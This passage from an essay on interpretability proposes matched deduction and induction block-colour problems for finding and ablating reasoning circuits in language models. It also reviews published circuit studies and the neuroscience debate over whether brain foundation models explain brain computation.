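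Both kinds of problem should use the same words and have the same possible answers. Suppose the model first reads that every block is red or blue, large or small, and round or square. It also reads that in the problems with examples, either size alone or shape alone decides the colours. In each problem, the model must then name the colour of one block, and changing a single word reverses the answer.

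| Task | Problem | Answer | Changed word | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens | If a block is red, it is large. This block is small. | Blue | "red" to "blue" | Red |
| Modus ponens | If a block is small, it is blue. This block is small. | Blue | "blue" to "red" | Red |
| Finding a rule | A large round block is red. A small square block is blue. A large square block is red. This block is small and round. | Blue | last "red" to "blue" | Red |
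| Applying a rule | Size decides the colour. A large round block is red. A small square block is blue. This block is small and round. | Blue | "Size" to "Shape" | Red |

In the third problem, the first two examples fit a rule based on either size or shape. The third example, a large square block, shows which rule is right. If it is red, colour depends on size, so the small round block is blue. If it is blue, colour depends on shape, so the small round block is red.

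These pairs still allow shortcuts. In both the modus tollens and induction tasks, the answer is always the opposite of the changed colour, so a model might use the same neurons for both only because they help it name the other colour. The researchers should add a control problem that requires only naming the other colour, such as "This block is not red." They should also include problems on which the shortcut fails. For example, if the rule is that red blocks are large and the block in question is large, the correct answer is that its colour is unknown. In the induction task, they can sometimes ask about another large square block, which has the same colour as the third example.

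To find the circuits, the researchers could use attribution patching on attention heads as well as MLP neurons. They should measure the effects at every token after the changed word, because some of the work may happen before the last token. They would then split each task's problems in half and select the units separately from each half. If J is the Jaccard index, D₁ and D₂ are the two sets for modus tollens, and I₁ and I₂ are the two sets for finding a rule, a suitable measure of overlap is

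J(D₁, I₁) / √(J(D₁, D₂) × J(I₁, I₂))

If the units identified from the two halves of each task overlap by 40 per cent and those identified from the two different tasks overlap by 8 per cent, the ratio is 0.08/0.40 = 0.2. A ratio near 1 would mean that the two tasks share about as many units as two samples of the same task do.

Overlap doesn't show whether the model needs the units, so the next step is ablation. The researchers would remove from both sets the units that matter for modus ponens, applying a rule or naming the other colour, and disable what is left of each set in turn by replacing activations with their averages. Suppose that disabling the deduction units lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on modus tollens, 10 on modus ponens, 6 on finding a rule and 4 on applying one. The selective effect on deduction is

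(30 − 10) − (6 − 4) = 18 points

Disabling the induction units should have the opposite effect and harm the search for a rule more. Excluding the modus ponens units also excludes anything that both forms of deduction need, as the contrast in Kean and colleagues' brain scans did. The researchers should therefore also report the results with those units included.

The tasks should be equally difficult for the model. If it scores the right answer far above the wrong one in rule search but only slightly above it in modus tollens, the same damage will flip more modus tollens answers. The researchers can choose problems with similar gaps between the scores, or add irrelevant premises to the easier tasks. They should also disable random units that come from the same layers and have similar typical activations.

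The researchers should control for wording separately, because the deduction problems contain "if" and the induction problems don't. They can state the same rule without "if", as in "All red blocks are large." If the deduction units matter only when the word "if" appears, they probably help the model read that word. The researchers should also select the units with problems about blocks and test them on problems about other things, such as lamps or invented objects.

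| | Separate circuits | Shared circuit | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the tasks | Low | Near 1 | Could be either |
| Disabling deduction units | Harms modus tollens more | Harms both similarly | Harms the harder task more |
| Disabling induction units | Harms finding a rule more | Harms both similarly | Harms the harder task more |

A difference in difficulty can't easily explain opposite effects from the two sets of units. The hypothesis of separate circuits would pass if both effects appeared in several model families and persisted when the wording changed. It would fail if the estimates were precise enough to rule out a selective effect of, say, 10 points, and the method had detected separate circuits in the transformer built to have them. A mixed result is also possible, with shared units for treating words as variables and separate units for the steps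 that follow. None of these results would settle which account of the human brain is right.

### Reasoning circuits found without brain data

Interpretability researchers have already described circuits for both kinds of reasoning without using brain recordings. For induction, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B infers abstract rules. Take the sequence "dog, pen, dog; sun, cup, sun; key, hat, ___", in which the third word of each group repeats the first. The researchers identified three types of attention head that work in turn:

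- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, convert words into variables according to how they relate to one another. "Dog, pen, dog" becomes something like A, B, A.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, continue the pattern of variables and predict that A comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up the current value of A, which is "key".

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested deduction in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 11 rules of logic. A typical problem states that A is true, B is false and C is "not A or not B", then asks for C, which is true. When the researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with averages, the effects were concentrated in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the logical expression and late layers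 for the question. The order of these stages stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it didn't just follow the order of the text.

They also copied activations from the original problem into the altered one, to see which tokens' activations would restore the original answer. Most of the effect came from tokens at the end of a fact, expression or question. On problems with two steps, the tokens for the facts still mattered in late layers, which suggests that the models keep using the facts as they compute the answer.

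All of this applies only to problems that a model solved in both versions. When the facts came first, the two Qwen models solved both versions about 76 per cent of the time, but Llama and Mistral did so only 38 and 35 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, so the evidence from Llama and Mistral may include many lucky guesses. The agreement among the four models is weak evidence about brains, since all four are transformers.

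These studies describe the steps of reasoning more specifically than fMRI studies of deduction or induction have, and neither needed a brain finding to locate the relevant parts. Attribution patching scores every neuron, so researchers don't need a brain map to narrow the search. But each study looked at only one kind of reasoning. Yang and colleagues' three types of head might serve only induction, or the first type, symbol abstraction heads, might also turn "red" and "large" into variables during modus tollens. Kean and colleagues' 2025 account of a single brain network for formal reasoning makes the second possibility worth testing, and so helps researchers choose which tasks to compare. They could test it by disabling the symbol abstraction heads in the block problems.

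A psychologist might have suggested the same comparison between deduction and induction without brain imaging, because the distinction is much older. To test whether brain findings help in the search for circuits, one group of researchers could derive predictions from them while another used only behaviour and known circuits. Both groups would publish their predictions before anyone tested them on the same models. If the predictions from brain findings succeeded no more often than the others, the findings would have added nothing.

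Neuroscience can still contribute methods. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them to advance interpretability. A probe or an ablation can reveal how a model works even if its circuits are nothing like those in a brain.

### Predicting brain responses and understanding them

The first premise depends on findings about computation in the human brain, and neuroscientists disagree about whether AI can provide them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or started building foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on recordings from people or mice. In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that predict brain activity will help explain it, and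 whether an explanation must include the body.

The case for such models starts with the patterns they can learn. According to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, neurons act together in patterns that researchers can recover from different subsets of the same neural population, and that are similar across individuals and related tasks. A network trained on many individuals can therefore learn the patterns they share. If a model learned such patterns from people solving reasoning problems, it might reveal shared steps too faint to see in any one person's recordings.

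The objection is that a wrong account can still make good predictions. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares the situation to epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the positions of the planets. It also describes a transformer that learned to predict simulated orbits without discovering the laws behind them. Such a model can fail when conditions change. Newton's laws imply what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun had twice its mass, while a table of past positions doesn't. Likewise, a network could predict the brain's response to modus tollens without predicting the effect of damage to one of the responding areas. *Breaking the jar* adds that a model of animal behaviour must include the body to provide insight into biology, because the brain controls muscles and not the positions of limbs. This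 matters less for silent deduction than for swimming, though people also use their eyes and hands to reason, as when they look back at a premise or draw a diagram.

Mariya Toneva takes a position between the two in The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. She argues that a high brain score rarely explains why a language model resembles the brain, and that researchers have to find the mechanisms inside the model and alter them. Her group did this to learn why models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex when people hear speech. To study deduction, researchers could disable the units a model needs for modus tollens and check whether it still predicts activity in the brain areas that respond to modus tollens. If its predictions became worse for those areas but not for the language network, the units would be a good place to look for a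 computation that people and the model share.
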